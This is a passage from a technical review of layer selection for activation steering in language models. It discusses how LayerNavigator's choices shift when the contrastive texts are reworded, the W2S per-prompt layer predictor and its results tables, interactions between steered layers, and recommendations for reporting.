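The models have 36 layers on average, and two layers picked at random from a 36-layer model would be about 12 apart. LayerNavigator's choice was therefore much more stable than a random one for the difference of means, but only slightly more stable for PCA.

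Even a shortlist of several layers can miss those that would rank first under another wording, if it is based on one score and one wording. For difference-of-means directions in Llama 3.2 3B, rewording changed all three of LayerNavigator's top layers for four of the six personas.

The study doesn't compare the effect of rewording with that of ordinary resampling. If a different random sample of the original texts also moved the top layer by four or five positions, the rewording would explain little of the shift for the difference of means. Running LayerNavigator on random subsets of the original texts would test this.

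### A large shift can be harmless

The number of positions a choice moves is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose steering raises sycophancy by 20 or 21 points at every layer from 12 to 18, and by 4 points at layer 20. Moving from layer 12 to layer 18 costs almost nothing, while moving from 18 to 20 loses most of the effect. The useful measure is

loss = effect at the best layer − effect at the chosen layer

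with both effects measured on the same prompts.

Le and Le don't report this loss, but they do report how far LayerNavigator's choice was from the layer that steered best when they tried every layer. For the difference of means, the average distance rose from 2.9 layers on the original texts to 8.2 on the reworded ones, and the distance grew in 20 of 30 combinations. These distances don't show whether steering performance has a plateau or a sharp peak across layers.

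In Qwen3 14B, much of the increase came from a change in which layer was best. LayerNavigator's choice for difference-of-means directions moved by only 3 layers on average, but its distance from the best layer rose from 1.5 to 12. The best layer must therefore have moved by at least 7 layers on average. One possible reason is that rewording left so little steering effect that noise determined which layer scored highest. If so, choosing a different layer would have recovered very little of the effect.

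Le and Le also plot the effect at every layer and mark LayerNavigator's choice, so readers can judge the loss in individual cases by eye. They conclude that directions from reworded texts could often steer better at a layer LayerNavigator didn't choose, which suggests that some shifts were harmful. The study's tables don't show how many, but readers could find out by calculating the loss from the existing curves, without new steering runs.

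Directions from the reworded texts recovered some of the lost effect on reworded questions, mainly for PCA and the difference of means in the medium and large models, and mostly worked as well as before on the original questions. Including several wordings in the contrastive sets is therefore a sensible precaution, but the layer needs checking again afterwards.

### Predicting a layer for each prompt

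All the checks so far assume the same layer should be used for every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) drop this assumption in *Where to Steer*. They measured steerability, the slope of a line fitted to the log-odds of the target answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A steerability of 1.5 means raising the strength by 1 raises the log-odds by about 1.5.

Using the best layer for each question instead of one fixed layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama 2 7B Chat and 86% in Qwen1.5 14B Chat. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. These gains are an upper bound, because finding each question's best layer required trying every layer with the answer already known.

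They designed their method, W2S, to predict that layer from the prompt. For each training question, they steer at every layer and record the best one. A separate text-embedding model turns the prompt into a vector, and a small neural network learns to predict the best layer from that vector. On a new prompt, the method adds the predicted layer's direction at that layer. W2S-Multi, described in the previous section, extends the idea to several layers.

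Gadgil and colleagues tested 13 multiple-choice behaviours, with 40% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. They also combined W2S with L2S, a method that predicts a different steering vector for each prompt.

| Model | Vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Questions steered as intended, fixed layer | Questions steered as intended, W2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
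| Llama 2 7B | Difference of means | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Difference of means | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | L2S | 1.89 | 2.07 | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Difference of means | 0.23 | 0.99 | 52.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | L2S | 0.87 | 0.98 | 77.5% | 79.5% |

With difference-of-means vectors, W2S raised steerability by 19% in Llama 2 and 12% in Qwen1.5, well below the ceilings of 55% and 86%. In both models, keeping the layer fixed and changing the vector for each prompt helped more than changing the layer. The gain was much larger in Qwen3 32B, but the baseline was very weak because the fixed layer steered barely half the questions in the right direction.

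The improvement also held when Gadgil and colleagues trained the predictor on plain prompts and tested it on prompts with an added sentence for or against the behaviour. In Llama 2, with difference-of-means vectors and a sentence against the behaviour in the user's message, steerability was 1.17 with W2S and 1.03 with the fixed layer. Adding these sentences is a milder test than Le and Le's targeted rewording.

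The evidence on free text is less direct. Gadgil and colleagues compared the total log-probabilities of given truthful and false answers, and of safer and less safe ones. W2S usually did better than a fixed layer. In Qwen3 32B, the share of truthfulness questions that difference-of-means vectors steered as intended rose from 51.6% to 77.1%. A judge model's ratings of written answers showed no substantial loss of fluency or coherence, but didn't cover whether the answers had become more truthful. The paper lists the same average truthfulness steerability for Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 with difference-of-means vectors, both with and without W2S, which looks like a copying error.

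Training the predictor takes about 0.8 seconds per behaviour for the difference of means. Combining the predictor with L2S takes 27 seconds for Llama 2 and 34 seconds for Qwen1.5, because L2S needs a trained network for every layer. Choosing the layer adds less than a second per prompt.

Collecting the training labels takes far more computation. Each behaviour needs 77,200 runs, because each of the 400 training questions is run at every combination of 32 layers and six non-zero strengths, plus once without steering. Gadgil and colleagues don't count this as extra computation because their fixed-layer baseline uses the same sweep. But a researcher who needs only one layer could run the sweep on 50 questions, which would take 9,650 runs.

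The predictor chose the best layer for only about 40–45% of questions in the two free-text datasets, but many of its mistakes may be harmless. On the multiple-choice questions, each question's second- and third-best layers still beat the fixed layer on average, though the fourth-best did not.

### Steering one layer can change the score of the next

Because LayerNavigator's scores come from the unsteered model, steering at layer 12 can make the score for layer 20 out of date.

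This problem arises when later layers respond differently to the shifted activations. Adding the same vector to every activation wouldn't cause it alone, because that moves both contrastive sets equally and leaves the gap and the spread unchanged. Suppose sycophantic texts have a component of 7 along a direction and other texts have 2, and a later layer adds 4 whenever the component is above 5. Without steering, the components become 11 and 2, a gap of 9. If steering first adds 5 to both, they become 12 and 7, and the later layer then raises them to 16 and 11, a gap of only 5. The later layer looked useful because it widened the gap between the two sets, but it no longer does so after steering.

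Nguyen and colleagues, who developed TopoSteer, tested a remedy in which they steered the first layer, ran the contrastive texts through the steered model, and recomputed the directions and scores before choosing the next layer. With three steered layers, this raised LayerNavigator's average across five models from 78.9% to 79.2%, but lowered standard TopoSteer's from 79.4% to 78.8%. With two layers, both methods did slightly worse. The procedure changed the steering vectors as well as the layers, so these results don't show the effect of updating the scores alone. They do suggest that rescoring by default isn't worth an extra pass through the texts for each added layer.

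Gadgil and colleagues found that layers chosen individually can combine badly. On the multiple-choice questions in Llama 2, steering at the top two predicted layers raised steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 with difference-of-means vectors but lowered it from 2.36 to 1.19 with L2S vectors. Anyone who plans to steer several layers should test the exact combination at the strengths they will use.

### What a paper should report

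Readers can judge a choice of layer only if they can see the alternatives. A paper should report:

- **The full curve over layers.** It should show the effect at every layer tested, with error bars and side effects, so that readers can distinguish a plateau from a single peak.
- **The search range.** This includes the token positions tried and any layers excluded beforehand. A best layer at the edge of the range may mean that a better one lies outside it.
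- **The strengths tried.** Readers also need to know whether the strength was scaled to the residual stream at each layer. Every strength adds candidates: trying three of them turns 125 candidates into 375, and raises the exaggeration in the opening example from 1.3 to about 1.5 log-odds.
- **The data splits.** The paper should give the number of texts used for computing, choosing and testing, and state whether the final test influenced the choice.
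- **The runners-up.** Their scores on both the selection and test prompts show whether the winner's lead persisted.

The report can be brief. For sycophancy, a researcher might report testing 25 layers and five positions at three strengths, using 128 pairs to compute directions, 32 prompts to choose among the settings, and 128 prompts for one final test. If layer 14 raised the log-odds by 4.1 on the selection prompts and 3.2 on the test prompts, while layer 16 raised them by 3.9 and 3.3, a reader could expect an effect of about 3.2 from layer 14 and would have no reason to prefer it to layer 16.
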